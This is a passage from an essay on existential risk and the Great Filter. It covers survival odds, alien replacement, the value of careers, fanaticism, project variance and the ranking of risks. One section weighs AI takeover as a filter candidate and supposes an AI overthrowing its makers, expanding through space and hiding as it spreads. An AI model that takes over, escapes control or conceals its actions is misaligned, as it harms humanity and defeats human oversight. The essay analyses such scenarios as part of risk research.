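*Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes two kinds of danger, following Cotton-Barratt. Nuclear war is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the weapons exist. A transition risk comes from a change that a civilisation makes once, such as building the first superintelligent machine. If the civilisation survives the change, that danger may be over. According to the critique, some dangers may also turn out not to exist, for example because such machines are impossible. A model that repeats all these risks every century underestimates the chance of long-term survival.

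A strong late filter has to stop almost all civilisations before they expand. Suppose a civilisation at our stage needs 1,000 years to start expanding visibly. At a steady risk of 20% per century, about 11% would survive that long, which is far too many to explain why we see none if civilisations are common. For only one in a million to survive, the risk would have to be about 75% per century. With a risk of 20%, civilisations would have to need about 6,200 years to expand. A strong late filter that works by destroying civilisations is therefore either a short, very dangerous period or a less dangerous one that lasts for thousands of years.

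The short version fits the time of perils well. Bostrom's preferred candidate, a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and nearly always leads to disaster, is a transition risk. The few civilisations that survived it would then spread over many light years, and a disaster in one star system would take years to reach the next. Thorstad accepts that this distance would protect civilisations in the far future, but says it would come too late to make our own time of perils short. That is a good objection if expansion takes thousands of years.

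The long version resembles Thorstad's constant risk and calls for a different kind of effort. At 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving 62 centuries is about one in a million. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that chance by only an eighth. Halving it in every century raises the chance to about 0.15%, roughly 1,500 times as high. Lasting institutions would therefore be worth far more than temporary precautions, if anyone could make them last that long.

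Other possibilities fit neither version. If technology keeps making destruction easier, the risk will rise, and surviving this century will be worth less than even the constant-risk model implies. If a world government forbids expansion, humanity might live safely at home for a very long time without anyone else seeing it. And if the filter is early, we can't infer from the silence whether the danger will pass. Muñoz Morán extends the model to more complicated kinds of risk in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* because the value of survival is so sensitive to these patterns.

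### Whether anyone would take our place

Even a long and safe future may be less valuable than it looks if other civilisations would use the same part of space if we didn't. Finnveden conservatively estimated that others would eventually take 64% of it. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a Forum post by Maxime Riché, gives a best guess of 84%, based on simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022.

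Both figures depend on counting the choices of our exact copies elsewhere as well as our own, which gives more weight to universes with many civilisations. Someone who counts only what they cause themselves should give most weight to universes in which our descendants would have space to themselves, because they would gain the most there. Riché finds that on this view the claim that others would replace us is mostly wrong.

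Riché mentions, as Hanson also argued, that another intelligent species could evolve on Earth after us, so extinction might cause only a delay, even in a universe with no aliens. But Riché adds that resources may decay before anyone uses them, so latecomers would get less.

As with Finnveden's estimate, how much this matters depends on how well other civilisations would use the space. If they took 84% of our share and used it as well as we would, preventing our extinction would have only 16% of the value it would have if nobody replaced us. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which introduces Riché's series, makes it a separate hypothesis that other civilisations would do about as much good as ours. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that aliens, another species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might do worse than humans on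 average. These are guesses, because nobody has observed another civilisation.

If nearly all civilisations fail, others are unlikely to replace us, so our survival keeps its full value. This only slightly offsets the lower chance of success. Survival is about six times as valuable if nobody would replace us as it is if others would replace 84% of our future, but a strong late filter could make survival thousands of times less likely.

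Replacement also affects only what humanity would do in space. Other civilisations can't replace the lives of people on Earth, so their existence hardly matters if the risk stays at 20% and most of the expected value lies in the next few centuries. It matters most if the time of perils is short, because nearly all the value may then lie in space. Even then, a sixfold reduction is smaller than the tenfold difference between a later risk of 0.1% and one of 0.01%.

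## One person's effort and the choice of project

Even if humanity's survival is worth a great deal, one person can contribute only a tiny part of the effort to secure it. Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on existential risk and together raise the chance of survival from 50% to 51%. On average, each person raises it by one in a million. If failure would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, each career saves about 8,000 lives on average, not counting anyone born later.

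Raising a probability from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds. The table uses the logistic curve to show how much the same addition raises the probability from lower starting points.

| Chance of survival before the work | Gain from all 10,000 people | Average share | Expected lives per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 percentage point | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 5% | 0.19 points | 1 in 5 million | 1,500 |
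| 1% | 0.04 points | 1 in 25 million | 320 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000004 points | 1 in 250 billion | 0.03 |

Whether 320 is a lot depends on what else the person could do. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, prevents the death of one young child for every $3,710 it receives. Someone who gave it $5,000 a year for 40 years would save about 54 children. On the table's assumptions, a career in existential risk saves more lives than that unless the chance of survival starts below about one in 600. A pessimist who puts that chance at 1% still has a reason to choose the career, but one who puts it at one in a million does not, at least if only people now alive count.

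### What the next person adds

Someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more person adds, which can differ greatly from the average share. In Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, with the difficulty spread over ten orders of magnitude from one worker upwards, 10,000 workers each add an average of one chance in 25,000 of success, but the next worker adds only about one in 230,000, roughly a ninth of the average. If the same ratio held in the first row of the table, a new recruit would save about 870 lives rather than 8,000.

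The next person can also add more than the average, for example by completing a team that was too small to achieve anything. A person who takes a job often displaces someone else who would have done it. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a drowning child and two passers-by. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who helps. She has saved a life if we count only what she directly causes, but the outcome is slightly worse than if she had left the rescue to Abdullah.

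The same comparison applies to a job. If the runner-up would have done the work 90% as well, the person hired adds only the remaining 10%, plus whatever good the runner-up now does elsewhere. An unusual skill, or a willingness to do work nobody else will take on, can therefore matter more than the importance of the organisation.

### What it costs to reduce the risk

An invented figure of one percentage point needs checking against published estimates. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider what the United States could do over ten years about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as any event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers, and combine Toby Ord's estimates to get a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Their proposals include prototype vaccines, better protective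 equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect all of this to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they consider 0.5 points a better estimate.

Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000 per life. Governments in rich countries routinely pay far more than that to save a life. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives and value each at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses. Even after discounting the benefit by 7% a year for a decade, they value the smaller cut at $646 billion. About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test without any appeal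 to future generations.

The costs come mostly from budget documents, but how much the programme would reduce the risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a vast number of imagined worlds that fit our present evidence, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk they start from, which is plausible for a programme of this size, but their better estimate implies removing more than a quarter, which is much harder to take on trust.

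The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it can use the cost of a disaster that has already happened. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, reducing that chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

These estimates imply far fewer lives saved than the opening illustration. If a career costs $150,000 a year for 40 years, 10,000 careers cost $60 billion. At Shulman and Thornley's rates, that sum would save between 75 and 375 lives per career, not 8,000. This is still more than the 54 children that the donor saves. But a philanthropist with the $6 million that one career costs could save about 1,600 children with bed nets. If only people now alive count, the philanthropist should therefore prefer nets to the *average* item on the list.

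Projects differ widely from this average, though. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion each for AI safety and governance and for nuclear risk, with nearly all the rest going to biological threats. If either $10 billion item achieved even a fifth of the 0.5-point cut, it would save lives at $2,000 each, which is cheaper than saving them with nets. Nobody knows how much of the reduction each item would produce, so the choice of project could matter more than the choice between existential risk and global health.

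### Tiny chances of enormous value

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this distrust is reasonable and why it is hard to turn into a rule. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

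There are only three possible responses. On a *reckless* theory, every swap is an improvement, so it is better to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. On a *timid* theory, at least one swap is not an improvement, so sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

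Timidity also has odd results. On one timid view, extra happy lives matter less and less as the total approaches an upper limit. The value of rescuing people from poverty today would then depend on how many happy lives there had been in distant galaxies long ago. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe, but they also point out that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good that we could be sure of.

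Wilkinson defends the reckless view, which he calls fanaticism, with an example from ancient history. Suppose you prefer a modest certain good to a long shot at a vast one. You are also unsure how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which nobody can now change. If your uncertainty is of the right kind and you count that past value in the total for both options, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. It would then be very strange not to choose the long shot. Yet you would choose it knowing that if you spent years studying the Indus Valley and settled the question, you would go back to the safe option whatever you found.

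Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is less absurd than its alternatives. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, permissivism, on which a person's preferences can be incomplete, and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

Work on existential risk can be justified without settling this dispute. One chance in a million is small but far larger than 10⁻²¹, and people buy bicycle helmets to avoid small risks too. If only people now alive count, the most that anyone could save is about eight billion lives. A chance below one in eight billion is then worth less than saving one person for certain, so ordinary arithmetic is enough to rule it out. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, whose $1,000 has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. Counting only people now alive, her gift saves about a hundred-trillionth of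 a life in expectation. Only the value of the far future could justify it, so the worry about fanaticism applies to her and not to someone with one chance in 25 million.

Ignoring small chances also works badly when everyone in a group does it. If each of the 10,000 people in the opening example ignored any chance below one in 100,000, all of them would stay at home, and together they would give up a percentage point of risk reduction, worth 80 million lives on average. Greaves and colleagues point out that the tiny number is the probability that *one person* makes the difference. The probability of extinction itself need not be tiny.

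### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Other people accept the arithmetic but don't want to spend their lives on something that will probably change nothing. In the opening example, there is a 99% chance that all 10,000 careers together make no difference to whether humanity survives, while someone who works in a clinic will almost certainly help somebody.

Greaves and colleagues don't call this preference wrong, but they argue that it isn't pure benevolence, which is a wish for the world to go better, whoever improves it. In one of their examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and the two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If Rio and Renzo are each cautious about their own record, both choose the safe project,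 and together they save four lives and do a little harm twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would also have saved four lives, but without the harm.

This example only partly applies to existential risk. Rio and Renzo's risks cancel out, which guarantees the pair a good result. The 10,000 people don't have that guarantee, because most of them succeed or fail together.

A second argument, which carries over better, is that caution about one's own record can recommend the opposite choice from caution about how the world turns out. A person who dreads the worst outcomes for the world, and thinks there is a serious chance that everyone will die, has an extra reason to reduce that chance. Doing so is like buying insurance, which usually pays out nothing. Only someone who dreads having personally achieved nothing has a reason to choose the clinic.

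Unlike the worry about fanaticism, this objection is equally strong whether or not future people count, since it concerns the worker's own life. Greaves and colleagues suggest that many people want their lives to be meaningful. That is a legitimate desire, and someone who would be miserable in a career with no visible results will probably do the work badly. But these reasons concern the person, not the value of the work.

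### Caution about a miserable future

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses a model with four futures to argue that caution about what happens to the world can count against preventing extinction if extinction is not the worst outcome.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
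| A middling future | 10¹¹ | nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction makes the other three futures more likely in proportion to their probabilities. Great happiness is 100 times as likely as misery, so expected value goes up. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 adds expected value equal to about a billion years of extremely happy life.

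Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a rule by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities and good outcomes less. In the version Pettigrew uses, the weight of the best outcome is its probability raised to the power of 1.5. A birdwatcher who followed this rule would value seeing 35 new species for certain about as much as an even chance of seeing 100 or none. This moderate caution greatly changes the model's weights. The weight of the happy future falls from 1,000 in 100 million to about three in 100 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises from ten in 100 million to about 15. The miserable future now has about five times the weight of the happy one, and the rule ranks extinction above survival. Pettigrew gets the same ranking whatever the initial probability of extinction.

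The argument may apply even to people who are not cautious themselves. Pettigrew imagines the leader of a roped party of eight climbers, who must decide without asking the others whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are cautious, choices made on behalf of future generations should be cautious too.

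Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this conclusion, and remains agnostic about whether it refutes one of the premises. There are good reasons to think it does. The result assumes that the worst future is exactly as bad as the best one is good. At the level of caution in the example, it reverses if the best future is more than about 2.5 times as good as the worst is bad. Someone who fears endless misery would also naturally try to prevent it. Pettigrew's example of such misery, a small oligarchy that enslaves everybody else for a billion years, would itself be an existential catastrophe, and work on existential risk already includes preventing it. When Pettigrew lets some of the money improve the balance between good and bad futures, preventing extinction soon becomes the better choice again, though not for people who are somewhat more cautious.

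The objection mostly disappears if only people alive today count. The enormous values in the model come from people who would live over the next billion years. For people alive today, extinction soon is close to the worst possible outcome, so a cautious rule gives it *more* weight. The exception would be a fate worse than death that began within our lifetimes.

### Why long odds favour varied projects

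So far we have assumed that each person makes an average contribution, but projects differ, and when failure is likely, the differences can matter more than the average. Suppose project quality follows a bell curve, and success requires one project to be at least three standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely quality varies.) A single project has a 0.135% chance of reaching that threshold. Now suppose people choose a more varied kind of project, with the same average quality but a standard deviation 50% larger. The threshold is then only two of the new standard deviations above the average, and a single project has a 2.3% chance of reaching it, about 17 times as high as before.

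With 100 independent projects, the chance that at least one clears the bar is about 13% in the first case and 90% in the second. The projects in the second case are no better on average, and nearly all of them still fail. This differs from the proposal to pick humanity's whole strategy at random, because many projects can run at the same time and only one needs to work.

The advantage of variety depends on where the bar is.

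| Position of the bar | Chance of clearing it, ordinary project | Chance of clearing it, more varied project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 84% | 75% |
| At the average | 50% | 50% |
| 1 above | 16% | 25% |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 9% |
| 3 above | 0.135% | 2.3% |
| 4 above | 0.003% | 0.4% |

If an ordinary project would probably succeed, more spread in the possible outcomes makes failure more likely, which is why a fire service wants a proven engine rather than an experimental one. If an ordinary project would probably fail, more spread makes success more likely, and it helps more the higher the bar for success is. Suppose the bar is three standard deviations above the ordinary project's average. A kind of project with one and a half times the spread could be worse on average by one and a half of the original standard deviations and still clear the bar as often. A pessimist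 therefore has a reason to support unusual projects that an optimist would be right to turn down.

All this assumes that only reaching the threshold counts. If every project instead adds a little to humanity's safety and the contributions add up, only the average matters. Making laboratories safe one at a time is like this, so steady, reliable work is best there. Searching for a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses is closer to the threshold case, because one success would make up for many failures.

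Nobody can count the extinctions an existential risk project has prevented, so it is hard to establish how widely such projects vary in effectiveness. The cost of saving a life by other means can vary greatly. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million when judging safety measures. Shulman and Thornley explain that American agencies base such figures mainly on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The department would count a measure as worthwhile if it saved lives at just under that price, but GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with bed nets is about 3,000 times lower. This compares the most that one agency will pay in a rich country with an average cost in poor ones. It doesn't show that research projects differ by as much, or that anyone can tell in advance which will be best.

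### Projects that fail together or do harm

The jump from 13% to 90% also assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. Projects that share a theory, a funder or a training programme tend to share mistakes. If the results of any two varied projects have a correlation of one half, the chance that at least one of 100 clears the bar falls from 90% to about 38%. If they are perfectly correlated, it falls to 2.3%, and the other 99 projects add nothing. A 101st project of a familiar kind may therefore be worth less than a first attempt at something different, even if the familiar one looks better on its own.

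A wider spread makes terrible results more likely too. If results follow a symmetrical bell curve, 100 varied projects have a 90% chance of including at least one that falls as far below the average as the bar is above it. This matters a great deal if a bad project can release a pathogen or start an arms race, but not if it can only waste its budget.

If a project would rescue a doomed civilisation with probability *s* and ruin a safe one with probability *h*, it changes the chance of survival by *s*(1 − *p*) − *hp*, where *p* is the chance of survival without the project. The project helps only if *s*/*h* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of survival without it. At even odds, *s* must be greater than *h*. If *p* is 1%, the project helps as long as *h* is less than 99 times *s*.

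This makes mistaken pessimism dangerous, because someone who wrongly believes that humanity is nearly doomed can accept gambles that would do great harm in a world with good prospects. Someone who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 50% should use the average, about 25%, and at that figure a gamble is worth taking only if ruin is at most about three times as likely as rescue. The formula also leaves out the lack of consent from the people put at risk, which is a serious objection to any project that could ruin everyone. The case for variety is strongest for projects that would do little harm if they failed and that other people can stop.

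### When the most optimistic group decides

Harmful projects are especially likely to go ahead when several groups can each launch them alone. Suppose that a project would do one unit of harm, and ten groups independently estimate its value, each with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit. Any one group has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the project would do good, but the chance that at least one of the ten thinks so is 82%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when no group is selfish or careless, because the group with the most optimistic error can act without the others' agreement.

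Shulman and Thornley see the same danger in AI, where the developers who most underestimate the risks of releasing a system are the most likely to release it. High odds of failure make the problem worse, because people who think ordinary work has failed are more willing to try something drastic alone.

If the ten groups instead went ahead only after a majority vote, they would launch the harmful project about once in 500 times. Giving each group a veto would be safer still, but it would also block good projects. If the project would do one unit of good, at least one of the ten would wrongly object 82% of the time. A group that finds itself alone in favour of a risky project should treat the others' reluctance as evidence against the project, not just as timidity. This matters much less for a project that can hurt only its backers, who can go ahead without asking anyone.

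### Telling luck from skill

Backing varied projects also makes it harder to learn from the results. Suppose 100 teams try something difficult, and skill and luck contribute equally to the differences in their results. On average, half of the winning team's lead over the rest comes from luck. A funder who gives that team ten times as much money and expects the same performance will probably be disappointed. People who copy the team's methods may be copying something that didn't contribute to its success.

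The same thing happens when funders choose between forecasts, before any results come in. The project with the highest estimated value has probably been overestimated. *.01% Fund*, a proposal to pay for projects that might each cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, accepts that asking applicants for such numbers could produce bad models, and that a fund might back projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths" on paper. It argues that overfunding projects at the start is not so bad, because later funders can be more sceptical before they spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

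That reply is good if the early stage is cheap and harmless and later funders reassess the teams, ideally with a second independent trial. If the funder judges the teams on their average over two trials, luck's share of the winner's lead falls from a half to a third. Nobody can run a second trial of whether humanity survives, but people can repeat tests of individual safeguards, such as whether a detector finds a new pathogen in waste water or a mask keeps it out.

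## Which risks and strategies to put first

A danger can be very serious for humanity and still be a poor explanation for why we see no alien civilisations. The EA Forum's entry *Great Filter* gives three tests for a late filter. It must stop nearly every civilisation that meets it, leave no trace that astronomers on Earth would have noticed, and be consistent with our own existence. The table applies these tests to the usual candidates.

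| Danger | Could it stop nearly every civilisation? | Would we fail to see it from Earth? | Is it consistent with our existence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | No, some would be lucky | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Doubtful, since life could recover | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered disease | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Physics accident that destroys one planet | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Physics accident that spreads at the speed of light | Yes | Yes, until it reached us | Only if it is very rare |
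| AI takeover followed by expansion | Possibly | No | Yes |

Asteroids fail the first test, as Bostrom pointed out. For nuclear war to be the filter, it would have to happen on nearly every planet with a civilisation and then prevent any recovery. Hanson's post *Our Likely Future Filter* argues that even a full-scale nuclear war today would not do this, because Earth can support advanced life for another half a billion years. Recovery might be slow, but water wheels and dams could power early industry, even though some people worry that a second industrial civilisation could never start without the easily reached coal and oil we have burned. Iron and aluminium are too common in the Earth's crust to run out.

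Engineered disease is a better candidate for the filter. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how long a civilisation lasts using two numbers, one for the lethality of its biotechnology and one for its people's psychology and social conditions. In the model, humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about behaviour. If half of the remaining civilisations die in each such period, only about one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 periods, which is few enough to account for a filter of any strength.

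But 80 century-long periods add up to 8,000 years, and the danger would have to stay just as high throughout, with nobody finding a defence or moving out of reach. If civilisations need only 1,000 years to start expanding, about one in 1,000 would survive long enough to do so. Disease could be a large part of a late filter, but probably not all of it. Like war, it would also leave alive other species that could develop civilisations of their own.

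A physics experiment might create a black hole, or a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere with far more energy than any particle collider can produce, so collisions at today's energies are unlikely to be dangerous. The comparison is less reassuring for experiments with no natural precedent, such as cooling matter to a billionth of a degree above absolute zero.

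The most extreme accident is false vacuum collapse, in which space itself drops to a lower energy and the change spreads at the speed of light. If civilisations set off such collapses easily, one would probably have reached us by now. Our survival alone is weak evidence, because nobody survives a collapse to observe it. But if collapses were common, most observers would live earlier in the universe's history than we do, so the time at which we live suggests that they are rare.

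### Why AI takeover is a poor candidate

An AI that overthrew its makers would probably gather resources, and nearly all resources are in space. If this had happened to most civilisations, we should see the machines' work in the sky, but we don't. Katja Grace made this point in a 2010 post, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. (A light cone is the region that something travelling at the speed of light could reach.) A filter has to prevent visible expansion, and an AI of this kind would begin one after ending its makers' civilisation.

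The astronomer Michael Garrett has nevertheless proposed AI as the Great Filter. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) treats the absence of civilisations spanning whole star systems as support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. But it also mentions the common prediction that any extraterrestrials we met would be machines, and suggests that AI could travel to the nearest star on small probes. If machines travel so well, a civilisation's AI should be easier to find than the civilisation itself. Garrett's proposal therefore works only if AI almost always destroys itself as well as its makers, or almost always stays in its home system.

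An AI might also expand so fast that we would get little warning. At 99% of the speed of light, an expansion that began a billion light years away would reach us about ten million years after its first light did. At 80%, the gap would be 250 million years, leaving much more time to notice it. Collisions with gas between the stars, and the need to slow down on arrival, make the higher speed doubtful. Some AIs might hide as they spread, but nearly all of them would have to do so for this to explain why we see none.

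None of this makes AI safe for us. If 1,000 civilisations had each faced a 10% chance of takeover by an expanding AI, the chance of our seeing no sign of one would be about 2 in 10⁴⁶. Takeover may therefore be much rarer, or something else may have stopped those civilisations first. They may also never have existed, in which case the empty sky is no evidence about AI, and a 10% risk is still 10%. Evidence for an early filter should therefore increase AI's share of the total risk, because it weakens the only reassurance we could draw from the empty sky.

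### When two warnings are better than one

If an expanding AI is a poor candidate for the Great Filter, then evidence that AI threatens us is also some evidence against a late filter. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, models cases in which humanity faces at most one of these two dangers but has evidence for both. Miller concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than evidence for only one.

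An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a late filter threatens us, a 30% chance that AI does, and a 40% chance that neither does. A panel of experts is 80% likely to be reliable, in which case it warns only of the real danger, if there is one. Otherwise it decides whether to give each warning by tossing a coin. If the panel warns only of AI, the chance that we face neither danger falls to 7%. If it warns of both, it can't be reliable, so we should ignore it and the chance stays at 40%.

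The result reverses if the warnings come from two independent panels. Suppose each panel always detects its own danger when it is real and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A warning about AI alone then leaves a 12% chance that we face neither danger, while warnings about both leave only 6%. Evidence about AI comes mostly from studying AI, and evidence about the filter comes mostly from biology and astronomy, so the two probably don't share many mistakes. Miller's argument should therefore give little comfort to people who worry about both dangers.

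### Poorly understood risks

Armstrong imagines two papers on nuclear war, when the accepted estimate of the overall risk is 10%. Paper A finds that the estimate left out many key facts, and lowers it to 5%. Paper B uses a massive model of international relations, extensive data and several lines of evidence, and raises it to 20%. Paper B is worse news by ordinary standards, but paper A gives more reason to think nuclear war could be a Great Filter.

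For war to be a filter, its risk would have to be something like 99.99%, and none of these figures is close. But if earlier researchers missed many key facts, others may still be missing, and the true risk could be very different from 5%. Such a surprise is much less likely after paper B. Suppose that after paper A there is a 2% chance that war is practically certain, and otherwise the risk is 3%, which averages to 5%. After paper B, the chance that war is practically certain is only one in 10,000.

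If someone's other reasons for believing in a late filter multiply the odds of the near-certain case by 100, the overall risk becomes about 68% after paper A and 21% after paper B. Someone who is sure the filter is early would leave the estimates at 5% and 20%. The two readers should therefore rank the same dangers in opposite orders.

Armstrong concludes that a late filter should make us worry more about biotechnology, whose risks are poorly estimated, but hardly more about asteroids, whose risks are well estimated. This is sound as far as it goes, but a poorly understood danger is not necessarily a filter, and ordinary precautions may achieve very little against a disaster that is almost certain. The argument supports research to narrow the uncertainty more than it supports heavy spending on the least understood danger.

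### Too little coordination, or too much

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson divides future filters into disasters of too little coordination, such as a war that a world government could have prevented, and disasters of too much, such as a permanent ban on expansion. He did not know whether more or less world government would be safer, but in *Our Likely Future Filter* he names a stable, restrictive world government as the main danger.

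Hanson extrapolates from long-term trends. People talk, travel and trade more than they used to, cultures are merging, and governments have become larger, more capable and more centralised. If this continues, he argues, a world government will eventually control much of life and suppress any dissent that might end its rule. He accepts that our civilisation may fall first, but he expects the same trends in its successors, even if AIs come to dominate society.

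He considers four possible end points:

1. Colonists leave the solar system and are free to develop as they like.
2. A catastrophe prevents any new civilisation on Earth in the time that remains.
3. Colonists leave, but Earth controls them permanently.
4. A world government prevents anyone from leaving.

Only the first avoids the filter. Hanson thinks the second is hard to bring about, because life recovers, and the third is harder still. That leaves the fourth. Once technology stops advancing, such a government would only have to keep control of Earth, not be flexible or inventive.

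The weak point is how long that control would have to last. Suppose the government has a one-in-a-million chance each century of letting an expedition escape. Over half a billion years, or five million centuries, the chance that none escapes is only about 0.7%. For even odds, the chance of an escape would have to be about one in seven million per century. A single escape might be enough, because the settlement of a galaxy would be hard to reverse. And for this to be the Great Filter, nearly every civilisation would have to produce a government that durable.

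Acting on Hanson's worry could also increase other dangers. Governments that cooperate can inspect laboratories, limit weapons and settle disputes before they become wars. Suppose closer cooperation cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% and added a 2% risk of a permanent ban on expansion. Even someone who considered the ban as bad as extinction should accept that trade. Hanson's argument is more useful for deciding how to cooperate than whether to cooperate. Agreements that expire unless governments renew them, for instance, are less likely to become permanent than a single authority with its own police.

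### Plans that other civilisations may have lacked

Obvious plans are somewhat less promising because other civilisations probably tried them and still failed. A good plan might use something those civilisations lacked, such as astronomical evidence of earlier failures. The earliest civilisations had no predecessors to study, but ours arose fairly late. If astronomers found a planet whose inhabitants had recently died out, humanity might learn the cause in time to avoid it.

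The better a danger does on the invisibility test, the less telescopes can reveal about it. A plague on a distant planet would leave nothing to see. A very advanced telescope might detect a nuclear explosion, but only if it were pointed at that planet at that moment. Slower disasters would be easier to detect. Many Venus-like planets in orbits that should suit life would be a warning about runaway warming, and a dark object with a planet's mass and orbit could be the result of a physics accident. Better telescopes have other uses, but they are a weak defence against a late filter.

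Rapid expansion is a more direct plan. The economist Wim Naudé recommends maintaining economic growth until humanity can create artificial general intelligence and expand into the galaxy, and even accelerating AI as a precaution. Whether speed helps depends on which dangers are largest. Suppose humanity faces a steady 20% risk of not surviving each century, and expansion takes 1,000 years. Halving that time raises the chance of surviving long enough to expand from 11% to 33%. If expansion also required developing one dangerous technology, with a 10% chance of disaster, the faster path would still be better unless haste raised that chance above about 70%.

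If the risk is a steady 1% per century, haste is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster stays below about 14%. Accelerating AI therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks waiting is very dangerous and haste adds relatively little danger. That view is hard to reconcile with the worry that a new technology is the filter, since going faster would leave less time to prepare for it. The discount for obvious plans also applies to expansion.

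A stranger proposal is to flood the galaxy with radio signals. Like Almond's proposal to hide, this would change the evidence about our prospects without improving them. If no civilisation at our stage has ever made itself known, sending the signals might seem to show that we are not like the ones that failed.

A posthumous warning makes more sense. Automatic transmitters could stay silent as long as they received a yearly message from Earth, and broadcast news of our last days if the messages stopped. This could save another civilisation even if it did nothing for us. We are probably not the first to think of it, either. If each of 1,000 civilisations in our galaxy had a 1% chance of leaving a lasting warning that we could detect, the chance of hearing none would be about four in 100,000.

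Broadcasting has its own risks. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin discusses how messages might attract aliens' attention and cites work suggesting that even listening could be dangerous. He also cites an analysis that found interstellar war unlikely. A transmitter that sends nothing while we are alive avoids most of the danger to us, but not to any survivors it failed to detect.

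### Research on where the filter lies

In 1998 Hanson argued that the standard accounts from biology, astronomy, physics and social science together predict a much weaker filter than the one we observe, so at least one of them must be wrong. He called for research in all these fields to find out which. He thought even bad news, such as evidence of extraterrestrials, would be valuable. Sandberg and colleagues add that when people are this uncertain, even a little information can change their beliefs a great deal.

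*The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) describes what astronomers should expect to find depending on whether the filter is early or late. If it is early, any life that got past it should have gone on to develop, so astronomers should find signs of advanced technology as well as of simpler life. If it is late, signs of simple life should be common, and signs of technology should be rarer the closer the filter is to our own stage. But Earth's present technology would be hard to detect from another star, so a failure to find technology elsewhere wouldn't settle whether the filter is early or late.

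The value of this research depends on whether the answer would change what people do. Suppose plan A adds one percentage point to our chance of survival if the filter is early and nothing if it is late, while plan B adds 0.1 points if it is late and nothing if it is early. If early and late are equally likely, plan A is better, with an average gain of 0.5 points. Learning the filter's location first would raise that average only to 0.55 points.

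Perfect knowledge would therefore make our effort only a tenth more effective, because plan B achieves so little even when it is the right plan. If plan B could add a full point, the same knowledge would double the average gain. Since effort probably achieves much less against a strong late filter, this research should get a modest budget. Work on the origin of life and on distant planets also has scientific value, so much of it will go ahead without help from people who worry about extinction.

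### Surviving or flourishing

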